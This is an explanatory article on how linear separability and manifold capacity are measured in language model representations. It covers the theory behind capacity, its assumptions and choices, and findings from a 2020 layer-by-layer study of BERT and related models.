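# Linear separability in language model representations: how it arises across layers and what it says about internal structure

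## What does it mean for a language model's representations to be linearly separable?

Two sets of points are linearly separable when a flat boundary can divide them, with all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the other. In research on language models, the points are vectors, which are lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Researchers label each vector with a fact about the text, such as which word stands at a given position, whether that word is a noun or a verb, or whether a statement is true, and these labels define the sets. They measure separability at each layer to learn how the model arranges information between input and output.

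### How a language model turns text into vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, called the token's embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

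BERT and most language models since are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so its value at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have contributed. Early transformers are an exception, because they normalised the output of each block, which re-centres and rescales the sum. Newer ones normalise the input to each block instead (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based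 Language Models*). In both designs, the model holds one vector for each token at each layer, which is the token's representation at that layer.

The readout follows the last layer and is a matrix with one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies each entry of the final vector by the matching weight in that token's set and adds up the products. It then turns the scores into probabilities.

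A model's training determines what its probabilities describe. Models in the GPT family predict the next token, and each position can use only itself and the tokens to its left. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict a random 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of these chosen tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with random tokens. They left the other 10% unchanged because people who use the finished model give it ordinary text without masks. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) calls the two families autoregressive and masked models.

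BERT therefore offers two kinds of vector to study. Masked representations come from positions where the word is hidden and the model has to infer it from context, while unmasked representations come from positions where the word is visible. An unmasked vector begins as the embedding of the word itself. All masked vectors begin as the same mask embedding (plus a part that encodes position) and contain no information about the missing word until attention brings in some evidence about it.

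### Class manifolds and hyperplanes

Suppose we take every sentence containing the word "light" from a newspaper archive, run each one through a model and store the vector for "light" at layer 6. The vectors will differ because attention mixes in information from the surrounding words, which vary between sentences. The cloud of points they form is the class manifold for "light" at layer 6.

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, like the surface of a ball. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, acknowledge that neuroscientists use the term for structures that often fail this definition, because of noise and because experimenters sample only a few points. We can imagine an underlying surface for images of a dog, since a camera can move smoothly around it, but there is no similar smooth path from one sentence containing "light" to the next. For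 language models, the safest reading of "class manifold" is therefore a labelled cloud of points that may not be smooth.

The researcher also chooses the labels. The same vectors for "light" could be divided into nouns, verbs and adjectives. A layer can be called separable only with respect to specific classes, and a layer that separates words well may separate parts of speech poorly.

The flat boundary is called a hyperplane. In three dimensions it is a plane, in two a straight line, and in one a single point. A hyperplane consists of all points x for which w·x = b, where w is a list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the coordinates of x, and b is a threshold. Points whose sum is above b lie on one side, and those whose sum is below b lie on the other.

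The simplest failure needs only three points on a line. Class A has a point at −1 and another at +1, and class B has one point at 0. No single threshold separates them: a cut between 0 and +1 leaves −1 with class B, and a cut between −1 and 0 leaves +1 with class B. The algebra gives the reason. If both points of A lie above the threshold, then −w > b and w > b, and the average of the two inequalities gives 0 > b. So the point at 0 lies above the threshold as well. (Putting A below the threshold fails in the same way.)

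The averaging step works in any number of dimensions. The convex hull of a set is everything that weighted averages of its points can reach, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. For two points it is the segment between them, and for a flat scatter it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around it. If every point of a class lies above a threshold, so does every average of those points. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, build their theory on this equivalence: to separate manifolds is to separate their convex hulls. Two finite clouds are linearly separable exactly when their hulls do not overlap. In the example the hull of A is the whole segment from −1 to +1, and B sits in the middle of it. (Chung and colleagues consider only hyperplanes through the origin, with no free threshold. Adding an extra coordinate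 that always equals 1 removes the difference, because the weight on that coordinate then does the threshold's job.)

The position of each of the three points still determines its class. A further processing step could make the classes linearly separable by changing only the format of this information, without adding any. If it squared each number, both points of A would land at 1 and the point of B would stay at 0, so a threshold of one half would separate them.

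### Linear probes, and why the boundary is flat

Researchers usually look for linearly separable information with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's representations while the model stays fixed. They label some vectors, fit w and b to them, and measure how often the resulting hyperplane classifies new vectors correctly. Repeating this at each layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), which applied a different method to BERT and related models, says that probes have greatly expanded what researchers know about the linguistic knowledge in such models, but that high accuracy need not mean the model encodes the structure in question.

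A probe can have high accuracy even when the points are not linearly separable, because separability requires every point to be on the correct side of the boundary. Accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. In the three-point example, the best threshold classifies two of the three points correctly, which is no better than always answering "A".

One reason to require a flat boundary, even though curved ones can separate more, is that the accuracy of a powerful enough classifier is no longer a measure of the layer. A classifier that could imitate all the remaining layers of the network would do as well on the input as on the output, so its accuracy would not change with depth. A linear classifier can do very little computation itself, so if it succeeds, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to separate the classes.

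Linear separability also concerns what the network itself can do in one step. A single artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. If that function is a threshold, the neuron divides its inputs with a hyperplane. The model's readout scores each candidate token with a weighted sum of the final vector, so the vectors that give two tokens equal scores also form a hyperplane, with the first token scoring higher on one side and the second on the other. Elhage and colleagues observe that every layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear map. The next component can therefore directly use any information that a hyperplane can extract.

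Linear separability means that information is easy for a network to access, but the network may also be able to use information that is not linearly separable. The feed-forward part of a layer combines many neurons and can build curved boundaries from flat ones, so layer 7 may still be able to use a class that is not linearly separable at layer 6.

### The untangling hypothesis

The idea of following separability from stage to stage comes from research on vision. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, ask why the brain finds it hard to recognise objects even though the eye supplies plenty of information. About a million nerve cells carry signals out of the retina, so each glimpse is one point in a space of about a million dimensions. As a face turns, moves or comes closer, its point travels over a curved surface. The surfaces of two different faces do not cross,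 but they fold around each other like crumpled sheets of paper, so no hyperplane can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox call such surfaces tangled, and argue that the visual system re-represents the image in a series of stages until a hyperplane can separate the surfaces.

Their main evidence is an experiment on the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the visual pathway for objects. Linear classifiers could identify an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 neurons there, despite changes in the object's position and size. Non-linear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same linear classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size from V1, the first stage of visual cortex. Using simulated rather than recorded V1 neurons weakens the comparison somewhat, but the result still suggests that the success came from the format of the inferotemporal signals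 rather than the power of the classifier.

DiCarlo and Cox also point out that a brain or a network can untangle object identity without discarding everything else. A stage could squeeze each face to a single point, which would make the faces separable but lose the pose. It could also flatten the surfaces and lay them side by side, so that one hyperplane would separate the faces and another would separate left-facing views from right-facing ones. We can therefore infer little about other labels from high separability for one.

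Artificial networks allow a much more direct test, because researchers can record every unit at every layer. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) measured manifold capacity in image networks, which is roughly the number of classes per dimension that a hyperplane can separate into two arbitrary groups. Capacity rose along the layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, two networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. In AlexNet, the effective number of dimensions of the object classes' activation clouds also fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 near the output, and their relative radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. A copy of the network with random weights showed very little of this change, so the architecture alone cannot account for it.

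These networks were trained to separate exactly those object classes, so it may be unsurprising that they do. Speech networks provide a better case. In *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020) examined Deep Speech 2, which learns to transcribe recordings character by character and never receives word labels. They tested 50 words, each spoken by 20 different people, and the words still became more separable in the later layers. Training on a different task did not always have this effect. When they trained a second, convolutional network to identify speakers, its capacity for words did not rise, but the same architecture showed a strong increase when trained on words.

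At each layer of a transformer, attention brings information from other positions into a token's vector. So if nouns and verbs become easier to separate from one layer to the next, we can't tell from that alone whether the layer rearranged what the vector already held, as in the squaring example, or added information from a neighbouring word.

### Separable, used, decided

Suppose a hyperplane at layer 20 of some model separates the vectors of true statements from those of false ones. We would still need separate evidence for each of the claims that the model knows which statements are true, that it relies on that knowledge, and that it has settled on a judgment.

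The hyperplane shows that the information is present in an accessible form, at least for the statements in the sample, but not that the model uses it. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a vector can contain a perfectly separable distinction that no later component uses. To establish that the model uses the distinction, a researcher has to change the vector along the direction that separates the classes, leave everything else alone as far as possible, and see whether the output changes.

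Even if a model uses a piece of information, that information may not be a decision about what to answer. The truth of a statement could be one of several influences on the answer, and later layers could outweigh it. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, any token in that reasoning could also change the answer. To show a decision, a researcher would have to find a state that already determines which answer the model will give, including when that answer is wrong.

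## How can separability be measured without training a classifier?

The accuracy of a linear probe depends partly on how the researcher trained it. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) lists several choices that can change it, including the optimiser, the penalty on large weights, when training stops and how the data is split into training and test sets. Manifold capacity, which Cohen and colleagues applied to image networks, avoids these choices because it measures separability as a property of the clouds themselves. The theory behind it starts from single points, a case that Thomas Cover solved exactly in 1965.

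### Counting the dichotomies of points

Take P points in a space of N dimensions. Each point can go on either of two sides, so there are 2^P dichotomies. Cover counted how many of them a hyperplane through the origin can produce:

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)]

Here (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. The formula holds for points in general position, which means that in any group of N or fewer points, none is a weighted sum of the others. The count does not otherwise depend on where the points lie.

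For example, the three points on a line from the previous section, at −1, 0 and +1, become three points in two dimensions when each gets the extra coordinate 1 that stands in for a threshold. The formula then gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 separable dichotomies out of 8. The other two put the middle point on one side and both outer points on the other.

Dividing the count by 2^P gives the probability that a hyperplane can separate a randomly chosen dichotomy. This equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 when P ≤ N and one half when P = 2N. As N grows, the drop around P/N = 2 gets steeper, because the share of heads settles near one half in a long run of tosses. In 10 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 91% of the dichotomies of 15 points and 15% of those of 25 points. In 100 dimensions, it can separate more than 99.9% of the dichotomies of 150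 points and fewer than 0.1% of those of 250. For very large P and N, the probability drops from 1 to 0 at P/N = 2, so the capacity for points is 2.

In BERT's 768 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 1,000 vectors in general position under almost any labelling, including a random one. We therefore learn almost nothing just because a hyperplane separates a small sample, and a useful measure has to account for the number of dimensions.

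### From points to clouds

Manifold capacity counts classes, each a cloud of points, instead of individual points. A dichotomy assigns each cloud to one side of a hyperplane, and the hyperplane must keep every point of the cloud on that side. Capacity, written α, is the value of P/N at which random dichotomies of P clouds in N dimensions go from nearly all separable to nearly none, with about half separable at the transition.

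Chung and colleagues find the limits of α by changing the size of the clouds. If every cloud shrinks to its centre, only P points remain and the capacity is 2. In the opposite case each cloud grows until it fills a flat space of D dimensions. A hyperplane can keep such a space on one side only if its weight vector w is perpendicular to all D directions, since otherwise the space would cross it somewhere. P clouds impose PD conditions of this kind and leave N − PD dimensions, in which w has to separate what are in effect P points. Cover's transition then comes at P = 2(N − PD), which rearranges to P/N = 2/(1 + 2D). Clouds of finite size lie between the two cases:

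1/2 ≤ 1/α ≤ 1/2 + D

For clouds with D = 10, capacity lies between 2/21 (about 0.095) and 2. In a 768-dimensional space, that means between 73 and 1,536 classes. The range widens as D grows, so the bounds alone are of little use for real data.

### What one cloud adds to the problem

Chung and colleagues find where a given set of clouds falls in this range by adapting a method that the physicist Elizabeth Gardner developed in the 1980s for points. All weight vectors w of a fixed length form a sphere. Each cloud rules out the vectors that would put any of its points on the wrong side, so the volume of working solutions shrinks as clouds are added. Capacity is the load P/N at which this volume typically reaches zero. Chung and colleagues calculate the typical volume by averaging its logarithm over random orientations and labels, using the replica method from the statistical physics of disordered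 materials.

The calculation reduces the problem to a single cloud, with random noise standing in for all the others. (Physicists call this a mean-field theory.) Suppose the cloud spreads in D directions. Together with the direction of its centre, that makes D + 1 directions in which w can affect which side its points fall on. The other clouds have random orientations, so their combined contribution to w in these directions is a random vector T, whose D + 1 components are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Sometimes T already puts the whole cloud on the correct side. When it doesn't, w needs a correction, and the theory takes the smallest one that works:

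F(T) = the smallest value of |V − T|² for which V·S ≥ 0 at every point S of the cloud

1/α = the average of F(T) over random T

The second line can be read as a count of dimensions. Each cloud uses an average of F dimensions, so P clouds use all N dimensions when P times this average equals N.

We can check this by hand for a single point, where T is one standard normal number. If T is positive, the point is already on the correct side and F is 0. If T is negative, the smallest correction moves it to zero and F is T². T² averages 1, but F equals T² only when T is negative, which is half the time, so F averages 1/2. The capacity is therefore 2, which matches Cover's count.

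When a correction is necessary, it points along the vector to one point in the cloud's convex hull, which Chung and colleagues call the anchor point. If the hyperplane touches the hull at a corner, that corner is the anchor point. If a whole edge or face of the hull lies in the hyperplane, the anchor point is somewhere within that edge or face. Replacing every cloud with its anchor point would not change the best separating hyperplane.

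A cloud's anchor point can change, because the hyperplane also has to accommodate all the other clouds. If those clouds rotate, the hyperplane may touch a different part of the hull. In the theory, each random T gives its own anchor point, and capacity depends on the whole distribution of these points.

### Radius and dimension

The distribution of anchor points gives two numbers that describe a cloud. Scale the space so that the cloud's centre lies at distance 1 from the origin, and let s be the offset of the anchor point from the centre. Let t be the part of T that lies in the cloud's D directions of spread. Then

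(manifold radius)² = the average of |s|²

manifold dimension = the average of (t·s/|s|)²

The radius is the typical distance from the cloud's centre to the part of the cloud that constrains the hyperplane, divided by the centre's distance from the origin.

Two extreme shapes illustrate the second formula. In a small round ball, the anchor point always lies directly opposite t, so the squared product equals the squared length of t, which averages D. In a thin needle, the anchor point can only lie at one end or the other, so only the component of t along the needle counts and the average is 1. Most clouds are longer in some directions than in others and have values between 1 and D.

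Chung and colleagues analyze an ellipsoid with 200 axes, ten of length r and the other 190 a tenth as long. When r is small, the manifold dimension is about 14, since the hyperplane mostly meets the ends of the long axes. The dimension starts to rise once r passes about 0.3, and it approaches 200 for very large r, although the ellipsoid's shape stays the same. So when manifold dimension falls from one layer of a network to the next, the clouds may have flattened, or they may only have shrunk relative to their distance from the origin.

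The usual algorithm is slow because it has to search for anchor points repeatedly. Yerxa, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Coding of Natural Images using Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations*, avoid the search by assuming that the clouds are elliptical. They can then calculate radius and dimension from the variances along each axis, which was about 500 times faster in their test. But their formula can give very different values. For the ellipsoid above, with points spread evenly over its surface, it gives a dimension of about 71 instead of 14. Dimensions from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same definition.

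Radius and dimension together nearly determine capacity when the dimension is above about 5. Chung and colleagues show that a cloud of radius R and dimension D then behaves almost like a single point that the hyperplane has to clear by a margin:

margin ≈ R√D / √(1 + R²)

The numerator reflects how far the cloud reaches from its centre towards the hyperplane. The denominator corrects for the length of the vectors and is close to 1 when R is small. Gardner's formula gives the capacity for points with a margin κ:

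1/α = the average of (κ − t)² over standard normal t, where values of t above κ count as zero

Without the denominator, R = 0.25 and D = 16 give a margin of 0.25 × √16 = 1, an average of 1.92, and a capacity of about 0.52. Halving the radius halves the margin and raises capacity to about 0.96. (With the denominator, the two capacities are 0.54 and 0.97.) Because the margin depends on the square root of D, getting the same improvement from dimension alone would require reducing D from 16 to 4.

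The denominator matters more for clouds of the size researchers find in real networks. Cohen and colleagues found a radius of 0.8 and a dimension of 20 near AlexNet's output. For those values, the full formula gives a capacity of 0.11, compared with 0.07 without the denominator. For larger clouds, capacity is close to (1 + 1/R²)/D, so shrinking them hardly helps if D stays the same. Going from R = 10 to R = 5, for example, raises capacity by only 3%.

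### Checking the theory against data

Researchers can also measure capacity directly by simulation, without relying on theory. They reduce the vectors to a chosen number of dimensions, repeatedly split the classes into two groups at random, and count how often a hyperplane can separate the groups. If one can do so more than half the time, they repeat the test with fewer dimensions, and if less than half the time, they use more. The simulated capacity is the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions at which close to half of the splits are separable.

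*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* reports this check for BERT, with 20 vectors per class and 51 random dichotomies at each step. The search stopped once the share of separable dichotomies came within 0.05 of one half. With 51 dichotomies, that share is uncertain by about 0.07, but it changes steeply with the number of dimensions, so the resulting error in the number of dimensions should be small. Theory and simulation matched closely across layers and across several kinds of label. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, found a similarly close match in image networks, although the theory mildly overestimated capacity where the classes were most separable. The theory may therefore slightly exaggerate the rise in capacity from a tangled layer to a well-separated one.

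A capacity value also needs a baseline, because a finite cloud has some capacity even if its label is meaningless. Suppose each of P classes consists of M unrelated random points. The hyperplane then has to deal with P × M separate points, and Cover's transition comes when P × M = 2N. The baseline is therefore

α = P/N = 2/M

With 50 points per class, the formula gives a capacity of 0.04. If the classes differ in size, M is the average number of points per class. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds* shuffled the labels of BERT's vectors so that each "class" was a random collection, and the measured capacity closely followed this formula.

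Capacity can fall below 2/M, although the paper calls 2/M a lower bound. M points can span M − 1 dimensions, and if they spread very far around their centre, the bound for flat spaces applies with D = M − 1. For 50 points that gives 2/99, or about 0.02, which is about half the baseline. A capacity below 2/M would mean that the classes are harder to separate than random collections of points.

### Capacity for one fixed labelling

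Random dichotomies are suited to measuring how well a layer keeps 80 different words apart, but not to a question about true and false statements, where there are two clouds and only one division of interest. *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (Chou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) develops a later form of the theory that handles this case. This version uses the actual labels instead of random ones, and calculates how many random dimensions are enough to separate the clouds about half the time. This number is the critical dimension, N*, and for two classes the capacity is 2/N*.

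To compute N* with the formula from Chun and colleagues, we first multiply every vector by its label, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A hyperplane through the origin separates the classes exactly when all of these signed vectors lie on the same side of it. We then form the cone of the signed vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums with nonnegative weights. Next, we draw a random vector t with standard normal components and find the point of the cone nearest to t, called the projection of t onto the cone.

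N* = the average squared length of the projection of t onto the cone

This average measures the size of a cone the way dimension measures the size of a flat space. If the cone were a flat space of d dimensions, the projection would keep d of the components of t, and the average would be d. If all the signed vectors point the same way, the cone is a single ray. Half of all random vectors then project to zero, and N* is 1/2. When the signed vectors point in many directions, the cone is wide, and separating the classes takes more random dimensions.

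In two dimensions, a cone that opens at an angle of less than 180° has N* = angle/180° + 1/2. We can apply this to the example of the three points on a line. With the extra coordinate, the outer points are (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the middle point becomes (0, −1) after we flip its sign. The cone generated by these three vectors covers the whole plane, so N* is 2 and capacity is 1. Squaring the original numbers moves both outer points to (1, 1). The cone between (1, 1) and (0, −1) opens at 135°, so N* falls to 1.25 and capacity rises to 1.6. The calculation is the same in thousands of dimensions, although two are far too few for a sharp transition.

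As a larger example, suppose 256 vectors are all at right angles to each other, with 128 in each class. The projection of t keeps positive components along the signed vectors and drops negative ones. Each direction therefore adds 1/2 to N* on average, so N* is 128 and capacity is 2/128, or about 0.016. Any other labelling of these vectors gives the same N*, so this capacity reflects no class structure. It matches the baseline of 2/M for M = 128 points per class.

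*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) notes that one can estimate this kind of capacity by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a unique best value. Because the computation has no training run or test set, it avoids the choices that affect a probe. But it also lacks the safeguard of testing on new vectors, so N* describes only the vectors in the sample.

A probe and N* also measure different things. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) describes the later theory as an average-case counterpart of the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the hyperplane with the widest margin. The support vector machine can use the best direction in the whole space, while N* depends on how separable the classes are in random projections of that space. If we add one coordinate to the 256 vectors of length 1 from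 the earlier example, +0.01 for the first class and −0.01 for the second, a classifier that reads this coordinate is always right, including on new vectors that follow the same pattern. Yet the cone hardly changes, and N* is still about 128. Low capacity therefore does not show that a distinction is absent, because the distinction may lie along one direction and be small compared with everything else that varies.

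The upper limit of 2 no longer applies either. If each class is a single point and the two points lie exactly opposite each other across the origin, both signed vectors point the same way, so N* is 1/2 and capacity is 4. Values for one fixed labelling are therefore not directly comparable with values for random dichotomies.

### Assumptions behind the 2018 theory

The result of Chung and colleagues is exact in the limit of infinitely many clouds and dimensions, provided that the clouds have random orientations and random labels. Assuming random labels is harmless if the researcher wants to know about random dichotomies. The assumption of random orientations is usually false for real data, because clouds for related classes tend to have similar centres and may also spread in similar directions.

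Earlier studies dealt with similar centres by removing the directions that the centres share before applying the formula. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, 2022) instead builds the correlations into the theory. For spheres, a correlation of ψ between the centres has the same effect as multiplying each centre's distance from the origin by √(1 − ψ), and a correlation of λ between the directions of spread has the same effect as multiplying each radius by √(1 − λ).

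For the same spheres with R = 0.25 and D = 16, a correlation of 0.75 between the centres halves their effective distance from the origin, which doubles the relative radius to 0.5 and lowers capacity from about 0.54 to 0.24. The same correlation between the directions of spread halves the relative radius and raises capacity to 0.97. Shared directions of spread help because w has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of every class, which is easier when the classes have them in common.

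*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for shared directions of spread. In its tests on pairs of artificial clouds, the critical dimension rose with radius, dimension and similarity between the centres, as the theory predicts, but it also rose with the paper's measure of alignment between the directions of spread. Chou and colleagues agree with Wakhloo and colleagues on this point, and the argument about perpendicular directions also supports them. The measure in the artificial test may capture something other than the correlation λ, so interpreting a change in axis alignment requires checking how the study defined it.

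Correlations can also distort comparisons between layers. Wakhloo and colleagues tested the earlier correction on an image network, and it significantly overestimated capacity in the later layers. An error that grows with depth could make untangling look stronger than it is. This is less of a concern for BERT, where theory and simulation agreed at each layer, but the same agreement may not hold for other models. Direct simulation is the safest check, though Wakhloo and colleagues point out that it becomes infeasible for large clouds.

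Chou and colleagues dropped both the random labels and the assumption that correlations between clouds follow a Gaussian distribution. They report that their formula agrees perfectly with simulation on recordings from several animal species. Some of this agreement is expected, since the formula uses the same vectors and labels as the simulation. But the older formula did not match the simulated values on many of these recordings, so its assumptions mattered in practice.

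### Choices that remain

The researcher still has to choose how many vectors to sample. Adding a point to a cloud can enlarge its convex hull but never shrink it, so capacity falls or stays the same as the sample grows. The baseline also falls, so a capacity of 0.05 is barely above the baseline with 50 points per class but five times the baseline with 200. Capacities from two layers can be compared if both use the same number of points, but comparing raw values across studies with different sample sizes is likely to mislead.

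The position of the origin also matters, because the hyperplanes in the theory pass through it. If two classes have one point each, and the points are at right angles as seen from the origin, N* is 1 and capacity is 2. Subtracting the average of the two points from both puts them opposite each other and raises capacity to 4. If we instead add the same very long vector to both original points, their signed versions point in almost opposite directions, N* approaches 1.5, and capacity falls to about 1.33. The distance between the points is the same in all three cases. A layer that only adds a large constant to every vector could therefore appear to entangle the classes, unless the researcher subtracts the mean first.

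Finally, the researcher has to choose the classes. If the classes are 80 words, a random dichotomy might put "market", "the" and "said" on one side and "company", "of" and "says" on the other, and few such groupings mean anything. A layer that placed nouns close together and verbs close together would make nouns easy to separate from verbs. But most random dichotomies would become harder to separate, because the centres within each group would be similar. The capacity for words could therefore fall as the layer became better organised by part of speech. Labels that are quantities, such as dates or positions, fit the framework less well, and *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) develops a separate theory for them.

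## What did the 2020 study of BERT and its relatives find?

Mamou and colleagues presented *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. They measured manifold capacity layer by layer in five language models from 2018 and 2019: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and the first GPT. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained longer on more text. ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, and DistilBERT has fewer layers than BERT and was trained to imitate it. All are masked models except GPT, which is autoregressive.

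All five models use vectors of 768 numbers, which is small by current standards. Llama-3-8B, a modest model from 2024, uses 4,096. The results therefore describe an older generation of models, and few researchers have repeated the measurements on newer ones. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) applied manifold capacity to the vectors of whole sentences, grouped by class label, to study how prompts adapt a model to a task. Chun and colleagues, who tracked capacity through step-by-step reasoning in 2026, still call the method's application to large language models "nascent".

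### Labels and samples

The study used five kinds of label: the word itself (80 different words), part of speech (33 tags), semantic tag (61 tags), named entity (such as a person or organisation), and dependency depth (22 values). Semantic tags sort words by what they contribute to the meaning of a sentence, such as negation or quantity. Dependency depth is the number of grammatical links between a word and the root of its sentence, which is usually the main verb.

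Mamou and colleagues sampled 50 instances of each label and repeated the whole procedure five times with new samples. With 50 vectors per class, the baseline capacity for meaningless labels is 0.04. The number of classes divided by 0.04 is the number of dimensions in which a hyperplane could separate about half of all random groupings of these meaningless classes. If the real classes have a capacity above the number of classes divided by 768, they are usually separable in the model's full 768-dimensional space.

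| Label | Classes | Vectors per sample | Dimensions needed if labels are meaningless | Capacity at which 768 dimensions suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 80 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.104 |
| Semantic tag | 61 | 3,050 | 1,525 | 0.079 |
| Part of speech | 33 | 1,650 | 825 | 0.043 |
| Dependency depth | 22 | 1,100 | 550 | 0.029 |

For dependency depth, a separating hyperplane would nearly always exist in BERT's own space, even with shuffled labels, because the 550 dimensions needed are fewer than BERT's 768. For the 80 words, one would usually exist only if capacity were at least 2.6 times its level with shuffled labels.

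### When the word is hidden

In the masked condition, capacity rose across the layers for both words and linguistic categories. Radius, dimension and the average correlation between class centres all fell.

We should expect linear separability to rise across layers at masked positions, given the model's task. Masked vectors start out identical apart from position, so at first no boundary could separate those where the missing word is "market" from those where it is "the". By the last layer, the vector has to let the readout score the missing word above the rest of the vocabulary.

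Training does not directly reward what capacity measures, because the readout only has to give the right word a higher score than each of the others. Suppose three words had vectors at −1, 0 and +1 on a line, and their scores at any point x were −x, ½ and x. The right word would score highest at each of the three points, yet no threshold separates the middle word from the other two. Random dichotomies of 80 words include many such groupings, so a high capacity requires the clouds to point in many different directions. Correct predictions alone do not guarantee this, but the fall in centre correlation suggests that the clouds' directions did become more varied.

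Capacity for hidden words is also limited because context rarely determines a word. "The company said its ___ rose" could continue with "profit", "sales" or "revenue". If the same sentence appears twice with different words in the gap, the masked vectors are identical at every layer, so the two words' clouds touch. Context is usually better evidence for the part of speech, since all three candidates are nouns. This may be why grammatical categories emerge in a model trained without grammatical labels, much as words became more separable in Deep Speech 2, which learned only to transcribe characters.

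### When the word is visible

The result for words reverses when the model can see them. Capacity for words started high and fell steeply across the layers, while capacity for the linguistic categories fell less. (One sentence in the paper's supplement has "masked" and "unmasked" the wrong way round for words, which contradicts the main text and the figures.)

Much of the fall in capacity for words is due to the starting point. At the embedding layer, the 50 vectors for "market" differ only in the part that encodes position, so they form a very small cloud, and capacity could hardly have risen from there. The cloud then grows as each layer mixes in information from the 50 different sentences. The cloud for a part-of-speech tag, by contrast, already contains the embeddings of many words at the embedding layer.

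BERT's training rule also discourages the model from copying the visible word straight to the output. Among the tokens it has to predict, random replacements are as common as unchanged tokens, so when a token isn't masked, the word shown is correct only about half the time. The model has to retain that word and also check it against the context. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the unchanged tokens crucial, even though predicting them is trivial, because they encourage the model to keep a meaningful representation of the word in the input.

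Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tested more directly how the training task shapes these vectors. They trained six-layer transformers on different tasks, using the same data and initial weights. From 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they estimated how much information each layer's vector contained about the token at its position. In the model that predicts the next word, this information declined steadily. In the masked model, it declined at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Because a position's own vector cannot supply information it has already lost, they suggest that the recovered information comes from other tokens in the context.

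They also looked separately at positions where the training rule had replaced the original word with a random one. Through the layers, information about the random word declined and information about the original word increased. This fits the account that a vector starts as a description of its input and ends as a prediction.

The recovery in the top layers is compatible with a steep overall fall in capacity because the two are measured differently. Voita and colleagues sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters and measured how well the cluster predicts the token. Any distinction between clusters can count towards that measure, whereas capacity reflects only the distinctions that a hyperplane can make between random groups of words.

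It is unclear how much better the categories held up than the words, because Mamou and colleagues report falls of about 0.6 for words and 0.06 for semantic tags without stating the unit. If the figures are proportions, words lost 60% of their capacity and semantic tags only 6%. If they are differences in capacity, semantic tags may have lost a large share of a small initial capacity. The second reading seems more likely, because the paper's fine-tuning results imply a capacity for part-of-speech tags of about 0.148 at the embedding layer, against 0.090 when fine-tuning had barely begun. That difference of 0.058 is close to the figure for semantic tags and is a 39% loss.

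In the paper's title, "emergence" means that classes become more separable from one layer to the next inside a trained model. For visible words, however, the largest change in the study is a decrease in separability. Writers on AI also use "emergence" for abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger, but a comparison of five models with vectors of the same size cannot test for that.

### One word with several parts of speech

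Categories can have high capacity at the embedding layer because different words have different embeddings. If "the" is always a determiner, its embedding is enough to identify its class. To test whether the model works out grammatical categories from context, we need words whose embedding doesn't determine their category.

Mamou and colleagues found 25 words that can be more than one part of speech. At the embedding layer, a word such as "light" has the same vector as a noun, a verb or an adjective, apart from position. The part-of-speech manifolds for these words became easier to separate in later layers, even though the words themselves were visible. The effect was strongest in the middle layers.

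This is the study's best evidence that BERT computes something about grammar, because whatever separates the noun from the verb must have come from the rest of the sentence. It is weaker evidence that BERT represents an abstract category. "Light" often follows "the" when it is a noun and "to" when it is a verb, so an attention step that copied in the previous word would already help to separate the two. Finding a hyperplane that separates them doesn't show whether the vector encodes the part of speech or the previous word.

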